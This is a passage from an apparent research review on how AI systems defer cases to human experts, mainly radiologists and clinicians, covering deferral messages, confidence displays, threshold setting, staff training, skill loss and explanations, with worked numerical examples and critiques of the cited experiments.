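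The fall from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Both comparisons use the cases without AI as the baseline, and every clinician did those first, so some of the extra misses could come from clinicians paying less attention as the 20-minute survey went on. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because Jabbour and colleagues assigned clinicians to them at random. But they report significance tests only against the baseline, not for the 5-point difference between the groups.

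A real confidence threshold would also hide many more correct scores than this one did. Misleading scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points here because nearly all of them were wrong. If an AI were right on 60% of the answers it withheld, showing them would do less harm, so hiding them would help less. The change in how clinicians respond to the deferral message could remain.

### Why the same message helped in one study and hurt in the other

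Jabbour and colleagues think the number of answers per case explains the difference from the wildlife experiment. When the AI defers on a single image, the participant has no other AI answer. A clinician may see a high score for pneumonia next to a deferral on heart failure. The pneumonia score gives her a ready explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and she may search less carefully for another. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily.

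Clinicians might also have read "the model defers to you" as a hint that the condition was absent. The message meant that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that clinicians should make their own assessment. Those in the deferral group had to pick this meaning from three options before they could continue the survey. That shows they could recognise it, but they may not have applied it 20 minutes later with a patient's chart in front of them.

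Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). Bondi and colleagues suggested that a sense of difficulty made their participants concentrate. If the clinicians also concentrated harder, this did not prevent the extra missed treatments.

Neither experiment varied the number of answers while holding everything else constant, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also differ in their participants and baselines. Bondi and colleagues compared the deferral note with images that had no message, but the people judging those images already knew an AI was involved. Jabbour and colleagues used a baseline of cases that clinicians treated before they had heard of the AI. A direct test would compare hiding all three scores whenever one is unreliable with hiding only the unreliable one.

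The split by earlier use of decision support is exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test it for significance. Clinicians who had used such tools before recovered all their lost accuracy when the AI deferred. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, though they had started from a higher rate. They were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession is unlikely to explain their recovery, because physicians as a whole recovered only 2 of the 10 percentage points they had lost. Experience with the tools may have helped, but a survey about past use cannot establish that.

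Jabbour and colleagues conclude that deferral should not be a default safety measure, and that each service should first check which errors deferral produces. They contrast their results with an article by Azad, Krumholz and Saria in *Nature Medicine* (2026), which calls deferral to humans a "first-class safety mechanism". In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may harm the patient more than an unneeded one. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see deferral recover 5 of the 12 lost points, but would miss that none of the recovery came from patients who needed treatment.

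### Asking for the person's answer first

On a deferred case, a service could ask the radiologist for her own reading and then show her the AI's answer instead of hiding it. Researchers call this a two-step workflow. In a one-step workflow, she sees the AI's answer from the start.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI's suggestion immediately with having them commit to an answer first. The 298 people who completed the study imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a suggestion for every student and was wrong about four of them. The first group had 152 participants and the second had 146.

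The two-step workflow made overreliance worse. Spillner and colleagues estimate that it raised the odds of a participant accepting a wrong suggestion by nearly 60%. They had expected people who cared little about the task to stick to their first answer. Instead, participants who had already spent time on an answer seemed more open to the AI's. They changed their minds 35% of the time when the suggestion contradicted their first answer. Participants' accuracy rose from 67% before they saw the suggestions to 73% afterwards, which only matched the AI's accuracy.

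When people use AI for advice, changing their minds at that rate can help, because the AI was more accurate than the participants. On deferred cases, however, the person should be more accurate. In the worked example with 4,380 deferred cases, the person and the AI disagree on 1,980, and the person is right on 1,230 of these. If people saw the AI's answer after giving their own and switched at random on 35% of the disagreements, the service would lose about 170 of the 480 correct answers it gains from deferring.

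Earlier evidence had favoured the two-step workflow. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which the workflow reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and another in which veterinary radiologists who read the image first agreed with the AI less often. Its effect may therefore depend on the task or on people's knowledge of it. Spillner and colleagues' own participants faced no real consequences and received no feedback during the task, and a third of them did not claim to know the subject well enough.

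Spillner and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the two-step workflow only when the AI's confidence is low. Their own result is a reason for caution, because if committing to an answer makes people more willing to accept the AI's, that willingness would do the most damage in low-confidence cases. With delegation, the person's answer is final, so the system can avoid this risk by not showing the AI's answer at all.

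### Showing confidence on answered cases

When staff can see the cases the AI keeps, designers have to choose how to display its confidence. *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (Lee and Tok, 2025) compared two displays. Participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and assessed the quality of the movement. Nine of the 29 participants were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation, and the rest were other health workers and students. The analysis covers 27 of the 29.

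The numerical display gave the AI's probability for its top answer as a percentage. The distance-based display used a different score, based on how close the case was to the average example of each grade in the network's internal representation. It plotted the case as a dot among its nearest neighbours, and users could click on the neighbours to see the patients they represented. All participants used both displays, with 14 videos for each. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

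Participants made the right decision 74.3% of the time with the distance-based display and 66.1% of the time with the numerical display, a difference of 31 decisions out of 378. About half of this difference existed before they saw the AI's output. On their own, they were right on 71% of the videos they later saw with the distance-based display and 67% of those they later saw with the numerical display. Seeing the AI's output raised their accuracy by 3 points with the distance-based display and lowered it by 1 point with the numerical display.

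The experiment can't show which part of the distance-based display helped, because the score, the plot and the example patients were shown together. Therapists' accuracy fell with both displays, from 80% to 77% with distances and from 71% to 69% with numbers. Eleven users preferred numbers, nine preferred distances and seven had no preference, even though the distance-based display worked better. Those who preferred numbers found them quicker to read.

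Lee and Tok also claim that the distance-based score is better at finding the cases a person should review. To test this, they replaced the AI's answer with a therapist's assessment whenever the score was below a threshold, and repeated this for thresholds from 0 to 1. The average F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed and false detections, was 93.6% with the distance-based score and 82.9% with the ordinary probability.

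This test favours scores with low values, because they send more cases to the therapist, whose assessments the test counts as correct. The distance-based score can't exceed 0.73 with two possible grades, or 0.58 with three, under Lee and Tok's formula. At every threshold above that maximum, the therapist decides every case and the result is perfect. The higher average therefore doesn't show that the score discriminates better. A fair comparison would send the same number of cases to the therapist under each score.

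### Who sets the threshold

Lee and Tok's interface also let some participants choose the confidence threshold. They moved a control and saw how accurate the AI had been on past cases above that threshold. In the example screen, the AI's accuracy above a 60% threshold was 54.55%. Seeing this figure would correct a user's assumption that answers above 60% confidence are right at least 60% of the time.

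The panel needs enough past cases to be reliable. An accuracy of 54.55% matches 6 right answers out of 11. If the panel was based on 11 cases, the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Showing the number of cases next to the percentage would help users see how uncertain it is.

Participants who explored thresholds accepted slightly fewer wrong AI answers than those who used the default of 40%. The difference was 3.6 points with the numerical display and 1.9 with the distance-based one. Their overall accuracy was about the same, at 66.4% compared with 66.0% for the numerical display and 73.6% compared with 74.8% for the distance-based one. They also took much longer on the assessments with AI, averaging 716 seconds compared with 391. Lee and Tok report 12 people in the exploring group and 15 in the other, but their percentages fit only groups of 10 and 17. Either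 way, the groups are too small to establish whether the threshold control is worth the extra time. Therapists rated the control among the more useful parts of the system, but novices did not.

If users choose what to delegate, their choices also depend on their confidence in their own ability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Each effect remained after the analysis controlled for the other.

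In a small test by Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, participants' confidence in their answers had no statistical relationship with their accuracy. A radiologist who sets her own confidence threshold for delegating scans to an AI may therefore keep scans she reads badly and delegate scans she reads well. If the hospital sets the threshold, it does not depend on her mood and can be based on records of how she and the AI each performed.

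### Estimating the person's chance of being right

Ma and colleagues looked for a better guide to when a person should rely on an AI than the person's own confidence or a threshold on the AI's confidence. Like learning to defer, their method compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's, but it estimates each person's chance separately and uses that estimate to change what the interface shows them.

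Participants used five facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The system used these answers to work out if-then rules that the participant seemed to be following, and the participant corrected the rules. For a new case, the system found the ten most similar cases with known answers, used the rules to predict what the participant would have said about each, and counted how many predictions matched the known answers.

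The system gave more weight to similar cases. Each case had a weight of 2/(2 + *d*), where *d* is its distance from the new case, and the system gave the remaining weight to 0.5, the chance of guessing correctly. If the participant would have been right on eight of ten cases, all at a distance of 2, every weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.65. An AI with a confidence of 0.68 would then be the better choice, even though a threshold of 0.70 would send the case to the participant.

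Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on 30 people, in cases where only the AI or only the person was right. Guessing which one was right would succeed in 50% of these cases. The method succeeded in 76.4%, compared with 66.7% for a threshold of 0.70 on the AI's confidence. The improvement was statistically significant, though Ma and colleagues call it not very large.

An experiment with 293 people tested three interfaces based on estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, and compared them with unaided work and with a display of the AI's confidence. One interface showed both estimates side by side. Another asked for the person's answer first when the person was more likely to be right, and otherwise showed the AI's suggestion immediately. The third hid the AI's suggestion when the person was more likely to be right, but still showed an explanation of it. All three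 led people to rely on the AI more appropriately, especially when it was wrong, and improved the accuracy of the person and the AI together.

The second interface is a selective version of the two-step workflow. It asks for an independent answer only when there is some evidence that the person will do better, whereas Spillner and colleagues asked for one in every case. This could explain some of the difference in results, although the tasks and comparison groups also differed.

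A hospital would find this method hard to copy. Simple rules suit the task of predicting income from five facts, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some people decide by intuition that no rule captures. A radiologist could not easily write down how she reads an X-ray. The estimates can also do harm, because a doctor who sees an inflated figure for her own chance of being right may become overconfident. The comparison itself is the easiest part to transfer. A hospital with records of its radiologists' past readings could estimate their accuracy on each broad type of scan and set a separate threshold for each type.

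### A cue that the threshold has been met

Ibrahim proposes a simpler addition to the screen, a cue that shows when the AI's confidence has met the threshold. He did not test it in his simulation.

The cue can matter on kept cases only if staff can open them and override the AI. In the worked example, randomly overriding 30% of kept cases loses 237 correct answers out of 10,000, and a cue that halved the overrides would prevent about 118 of those losses. But the AI is wrong on about 790 of the kept cases. If staff were good at finding those, a cue that discouraged overrides would lower accuracy.

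A cue with only two states also looks the same in very different cases. In the worked example the best threshold is 0.719, where the person and the AI are equally accurate. On average, an override at a confidence of 0.72 therefore has almost no effect on the chance of a right answer, while one at 0.99 lowers it by 27 percentage points. Staff who see only that the AI has met the threshold cannot tell these cases apart. They could if the cue showed the confidence as a number, although people in Lee and Tok's study did slightly worse with a number on the screen than they had done alone.

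The subtask interface built by Xu and colleagues has a cue similar to Ibrahim's. It put a green badge on the parts of a question where the AI was confident and highlighted in orange the parts that needed a human answer. Participants could comment on the green parts but did not have to. Xu and colleagues tested the method as a whole and did not compare screens with and without the badges. Still, the method's failure on the deception tasks shows a limit of such cues, because the badges directed people to doubtful parts of a question when the danger lay in the whole conversation.

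On deferred cases, a cue that the AI has not met the threshold is a deferral message, so the experiments on deferral messages apply directly. For a single yes-or-no answer, Bondi and colleagues' results support showing the message without the AI's prediction. For a patient with several possible conditions, the screen would mix cues. It might mark pneumonia as above the threshold and heart failure as below it, which closely resembles the display that led clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study to miss more treatments.

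The cue also depends on staff understanding what the threshold means. In Lee and Tok's example, cases above a 60% threshold had an accuracy of only 54.55%. Staff would learn more from the AI's measured accuracy on kept cases than from the fact that a score has passed 0.90. *Enhancing AI Use* offers some support for showing both. It studied the effects of showing people the AI's certainty before they delegate and its actual performance afterwards, and concludes that a single piece of information can be useless or even harmful, while a combination can help people delegate the right tasks. None of these experiments compared kept cases with and without a threshold cue, so the cue's effect on overrides is still unknown.

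## User training

A cue that the AI has met its threshold helps only staff who know what the threshold means, which a service would teach them in training. Training can also teach staff how AI works in general, where this system fails, how good they are at the task themselves, and what a deferral means. Each kind of knowledge should change specific terms of the gain formula.

| What staff learn | Terms it should change | Where it can matter |
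|---|---|---|
| How AI works in general | Share overridden, share copied | Cases where staff see the AI's answer |
| Where this system fails | Which answers staff override or copy | Cases where staff see the AI's answer |
| How good they are themselves | Share overridden, share copied | Cases where staff see the AI's answer |
| What a deferral means | Share copied, human accuracy on deferred cases | All deferred cases |

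If a service hides all the AI's answers, only the last row applies, because staff have nothing to override or copy. Most of the experiments on training let people choose whether to rely on the AI.

### General knowledge about AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants' AI literacy, measured beforehand by questionnaire, had no reliable effect on whether they delegated, but their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did. The 240 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and were not professionals working in their own field. The tasks were checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. On each of ten cases per task, participants either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures.

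This is weaker evidence against general AI courses than it looks. The study did not train participants but compared people whose AI literacy already differed. The analysis also held participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy constant when estimating the effect of literacy, so it would miss any effect literacy has through those beliefs. There may be such an effect, because participants with higher literacy scores expected the AI to be more accurate before they had seen any of its answers. Those higher expectations would have suited the picture questions but misled participants on the grammar questions.

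An earlier study by Pinski and colleagues (2023) is more favourable to general knowledge. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, reports that the study found AI-literate users align their delegation with their own assessments. That raises accuracy only if the assessments are right. A radiologist who wrongly believes that the AI misreads scans of elderly patients does more damage by overriding it every time than by overriding it rarely.

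People who know a lot about AI may also be reluctant to accept its answers without checking them. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 engineering students, most of them computer scientists, how they would use an AI on a future task like the one they had just done. They chose to use it and check its output in 59% of cases, and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating, they chose checking more often than full delegation (37 cases against 27). The study recorded only stated intentions and had no comparison group that knew less about AI. Still, under a threshold rule, staff are supposed to accept kept answers without checking them, and a general AI course might not make them more willing to do so.

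*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI for chest X-rays for four years. One radiologist said that users need to know where the answers come from but not how the algorithms work. Another said that she and her colleagues had learned what the AI often gets wrong and check those findings again. These are opinions, but they come from people who do the job in the hospital example.

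If beliefs about accuracy drive delegation, training should target those beliefs, which change slowly. Suppose a radiologist thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten of its answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate by 6.4 percentage points. Participants in the multi-task experiment adjusted their estimates by about half as much as the rule prescribes, or about 3 points in this example. Their beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. A demonstration on easy scans might therefore lead radiologists to overestimate the AI's accuracy on difficult ones.

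### Teaching where the system fails

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people a system's weak areas through examples. Online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of them first studied nine examples. For each example, the worker answered the question or handed it to the AI, and then learned the correct answer and the AI's answer. The worker next saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote a rule for when to use the AI.

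The taught workers then answered 15 new questions without feedback. They could press a button to let the AI answer, but they couldn't see its answer first. Another fifty workers had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding, which gave them an advantage.

Overall, workers scored almost the same with lessons (58.2) as without (57.6) on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's words matched the correct one. Taught workers scored 10 points higher than untaught workers on questions they answered themselves, but 7 points lower on questions they gave to the AI, because they handed over more that it got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that some untaught workers handed over questions when they already agreed with the AI's answer, because this was easier than selecting the answer themselves.

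Half of the taught workers wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at questions about a particular topic. These workers scored 9 points higher than the other half, but they may have been more attentive to begin with. Even they often ignored their own rules. When they used the AI, their answers scored only 53.4, although the AI was perfect on the topics it was good at. On topics that no example had covered, taught workers did no better than untaught ones, though there were too few such questions for a precise comparison.

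Because so many people drew the wrong lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) generated the rules automatically in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their method starts with records of what people answer alone and when they rely on the AI. It groups similar cases and looks for groups in which people's habits reduce accuracy the most, because they ignore an AI that is usually right or follow one that is usually wrong. A language model then describes each group in words and refines the description using examples from inside and outside the group. People need no lesson about cases where the AI does badly but everyone already ignores it.

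In each lesson, participants answered a case with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description of the group of cases, advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. They could also look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred road images, and answering multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. During the test itself, some groups also saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI.

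| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 points, the only significant difference that lessons or recommendations made on either task. Participants who had lessons also took 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Those given simpler lessons, which used an older way of finding weak areas and left out the descriptions, reached 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than no lessons. The descriptions may matter, but Mozannar and colleagues did not test the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson.

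The "no lessons" group had some training, because everyone read a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on different kinds of image. For example, the AI was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights but 62% accurate on those with one to four. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to a good fact sheet. They added nothing on the multiple-choice questions, possibly because the AI was 20 points more accurate than people and its written reasons often included expressions of doubt.

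Lessons like these could help staff choose better which kept cases to override. In the worked example, staff who override 500 random kept cases lose about 70 correct answers. If the 500 cases instead came from a known weak area, where the AI is right only 60% of the time despite its high confidence, staff who are right 71.9% of the time would gain about 60 correct answers by overriding them.

But if software can recognise the weak area, the service could send those cases to people automatically. That would be more reliable than relying on staff to remember a rule, because the workers who wrote accurate rules often failed to follow them. Lessons are more useful for weaknesses that staff can recognise and the software can't, such as a problem that shows up only in a patient's history.

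### Judging one's own ability

To decide whether to rely on an AI, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. According to Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that people delegate badly because they misjudge what they know, whereas AI judges what it knows and delegates to people efficiently.

This is another reason not to let staff choose what to delegate, but misjudging their own accuracy also matters if they can override the AI's answers on kept cases. Suppose the person in the worked example is right on 71.9% of cases but believes she is right on 90%. She overrides the AI whenever its confidence is below 0.90, which has the same effect as setting the threshold at 0.90. Out of 10,000 cases, she would replace 3,620 of the AI's answers and lose about 328 correct ones, more than two-thirds of the 480 that delegation had gained.

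The obvious remedy is to show her how often she was right on past cases of each type. The traffic-light lessons gave participants feedback on their own answers, but they also gave information about the AI, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the feedback contributed. The lessons also included people's average accuracy, which could mislead someone much better or worse than average.

### Practice with misleading confidence scores

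A service that displays confidence scores might also expect staff to learn from experience how far to trust them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people from Prolific. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI claimed that one colour had the most dots and gave its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

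Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score over 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in all four versions. In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to accept answers only when confidence was above 75%. In the reversed version, low confidence meant that the AI was probably right.

| Kind of score | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
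|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, so people can learn to discount an AI that overstates its confidence. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants had not learned by the later trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the scores instead of reading them backwards.

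Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for the accuracy *v* that a person expects when the AI reports confidence *c*:

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. Participants in the overconfident group learned to trust the AI less overall (*b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9) but to respond more strongly to differences in its confidence (*w* rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8). With those values, a person would start out thinking that an answer at 60% confidence had about a 70% chance of being right, and finish thinking it had about a 32% chance.

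The experiment's conditions were much more favorable to learning than a hospital's. The AI's scores separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 when calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used. The models' scores in Shi and colleagues' study separated them far less well. Participants were also told the correct answer after every trial, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a diagnosis and never hear about most kept scans. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, and they did not test whether the learning lasted beyond one session. A hospital that knows its scores are overconfident should correct the scores, which is easier than retraining every radiologist to discount them.

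### What a deferral means

Staff can infer from a deferral that the AI is less likely than usual to be right about the case. In the worked example, the AI is right on 75.0% of all cases but only 61.0% of those it defers. A person who is right 71.9% of the time and knows only the AI's overall accuracy would have good reason to copy its answer when she sees it. She needs to know its accuracy on deferred cases to see that copying is a mistake. If training reduced the share of answers copied from a half to a quarter, the service would get about 120 more correct answers out of 10,000.

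Staff also need to know that a deferral is not a hint about the answer. Jabbour and colleagues checked that clinicians could recognise the correct meaning of the deferral message, but everyone in the deferral group had to pass the check, so the experiment can't show whether the check helped. Answering one quiz question correctly is also weak training, because it involves no practice and no feedback on real cases.

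Delegation may work even when people don't know about it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* reports that Hemmer and colleagues found that performance and satisfaction improved when an AI delegated cases to people, whether or not they were aware of it. Teaching staff what a deferral means is therefore most important where they see the AI's doubtful answer, or where they see its answers to some questions about a patient and a deferral on others, as in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

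### Loss of skill

Training can also wear off because the work has changed. A radiologist who used to read 1,000 scans and now reads only the 200 that the AI defers gets a fifth of the practice, and she sees few ordinary healthy lungs to compare with the doubtful ones. If the screen shows her the AI's answers and she relies on them, she gets even less practice. A fall of 5 percentage points in her accuracy would remove 219 of the 480 correct answers gained in the worked example, and a fall of 10.9 points would remove them all.

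The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), as Yao reports, found that after hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without the AI. But the study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop.

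Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though most of them study learners. In one that Yao describes, secondary-school students with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% better grades in mathematics practice but 17% worse grades in later exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice grades without lowering exam grades. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, among those who had used AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly.

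Other evidence counts against a general decline in skill. When a call centre's AI assistant went down, staff who had worked with it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. Players who trained with chess computers improved their ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The fact-checkers in the experiment that Xu and colleagues describe also got better at the task over time. Skill loss seems to depend on whether people keep doing the thinking themselves.

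Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe who used AI, so he looked for patterns that AI use would probably leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these patterns more strongly improved their ratings slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation increase in the patterns. The relationship was not significant among users who had also reached elite contests that forbid AI. These are associations among unusually keen programmers, and good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt.

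Most of this evidence concerns people who do their tasks with an AI's help. Delegation takes tasks away from them, which is closer to what Beane (2019), which Yao also discusses, found with robotic surgery. Expert surgeons could do more of each operation from the console, so trainees took part less and the approved way of learning surgery stopped working. Radiology trainees could face a similar problem if the AI handles the easy scans they would have learned from. None of these studies measured the effect of seeing only hard cases, so the size of that risk for experienced staff is uncertain.

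A hospital can limit the risk by giving each radiologist some ordinary scans to read without the AI. Scans from the audit sample would serve both this purpose and the checking of the AI's accuracy, provided that the radiologist reads them before seeing its answers.

### What a session would contain and how to test it

A training session could reasonably follow the traffic-light lessons, using scans with known diagnoses from the hospital's own archive. It would start with a sheet giving the accuracy of the AI and of the radiologists on kept scans, deferred scans and each main type of scan. The radiologist would then work through the AI's known weak areas. In each, she would read an example, find out whether she and the AI were right, study the rule and more examples, and later repeat the examples she got wrong.

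Next she would read a set of deferred scans on the same screen she will use at work, and then see her accuracy. If that screen shows confidence scores, she would also need practice using them. Li and Steyvers' participants had 50 trials, but 50 random kept scans from an AI that is right on 97% of them would contain only one or two errors. The session would need extra errors, and the trainer would have to tell radiologists that these were added, or they would think the AI is worse than it is.

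To test whether the session works, the hospital could randomly assign radiologists either to take it or to spend the same time on a general AI course. Both groups would then read new scans without feedback. The hospital should separately measure how often they override the AI's wrong and right answers on kept scans, how often they follow its wrong answers on deferred scans if the screen shows them, and how accurate they are alone. Total accuracy can hide the session's effects. In the Wikipedia experiment, the totals were almost equal even though taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they gave to the AI. A written quiz is not enough either, since people who could state the right rule often didn't follow it.

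Such a trial need not be huge if the effect is large. Each group would need to make a little over 90 judgements on wrong AI answers to detect, with the usual 80% power, a rise from 30% to 50% in the share that radiologists override. That is about ten radiologists with ten wrong answers each, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the lessons had lasted, and the scans that radiologists read alone would show whether their own skill had declined.

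## Explanations

Training teaches staff where an AI tends to fail, while an explanation concerns the specific case they are reviewing. Explanations can also help developers find faults, and some laws give people a right to them. In delegation, explanations can raise accuracy only by changing which answers people accept or by helping people judge the case themselves.

### What each kind lets a person check

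| Kind | What the radiologist sees | What she can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Bars showing how far each fact about the patient pushed the answer up or down | Whether the facts are correct and medically relevant | Whether the AI gave them the right weight |
| Heatmap | Colour over the parts of the scan that most affected the answer | Whether the AI used the lungs or, say, a label in the corner | Whether it read that part correctly |
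| Similar cases | Past scans with known diagnoses | Whether the scans really look alike | Whether the AI relied on the likeness she sees |
| Written reasons | An argument for the answer, perhaps with sources | Whether the facts, logic and sources hold up | How the AI actually reached the answer |

SHAP, a common way to calculate feature importance, is one of the methods that health researchers use most, according to Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. It gives each fact about a patient a share of the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk. Suppose the average risk of pneumonia is 20%, which is what an AI predicts with no information about a patient. It predicts 40% given only her fever, 50% given only her low oxygen, and 80% given both. The fever adds 20 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so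 its share is the average of the two, 25. Low oxygen adds 30 or 40, so its share is 35. The two shares add up to the 60-point difference.

Other methods divide credit among the inputs differently and can give different reasons for the same answer. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed clinicians two sets of reasons, each from a different method, for a correct alert about a deteriorating patient. The main reason from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the ward's alarm, but none of the three reasons from the other method did.

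Written reasons from a language model are further removed from its workings. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such an explanation is an argument that the answer is correct, and that the model may have given the answer for other reasons. A radiologist can still use the argument, because she can check its claims against the scan, but even if it is sound, she can't conclude that the AI used it to reach its answer.

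### The acceptance test

An explanation helps people judge an AI's answers only if it raises their acceptance of right answers more than their acceptance of wrong ones. If it raises both equally, people follow the AI more often but are no better at telling when they should.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist decides whether to accept each answer. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise these rates to 90% and 50%. Since there are only two possible answers, she gets the right one whenever she rejects a wrong one.

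| | AI right on 800 scans | AI right on 400 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts, before and after | 640, then 720 | 320, then 360 |
| Wrong answers she rejects, before and after | 120, then 100 | 360, then 300 |
| Her correct decisions, before and after | 760, then 820 | 680, then 660 |

The same explanation adds 6 percentage points of accuracy with one AI and removes 2 with the other. In general, if *p* is the AI's accuracy on the cases people see,

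change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

If an explanation raises the rates at which a radiologist accepts the AI's correct and incorrect answers by the same amount, accuracy falls when the AI is right in less than half of cases. Accuracy rises when the AI is right more often than that, but the hospital could get the same gain by telling the radiologist to trust the AI more. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has helped anyone spot a mistake.

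Assuming equal rises is also generous. People usually agree with a larger share of the AI's right answers than of its wrong ones before they start relying on it more, as in the wildlife experiment, so a larger share of the wrong answers is left for them to adopt. If the person in the worked example, who is right 71.9% of the time, copies the AI on a random 10% of cases, her acceptance of its right answers rises by 2.8 percentage points and her acceptance of its wrong answers by 7.2. This lowers her accuracy by 1.1 points on deferred cases, where the AI is right 61.0% of the time.

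### Experiments with reviews, X-rays and throats

By 2020, many studies had found that people were more accurate when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they compared, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with an AI and explanations 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Explanations could have produced that gain just by getting people to follow the AI, which was much more accurate than they were.

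Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers either decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right on 84% of them, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65%. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. Each group had about 100 workers.

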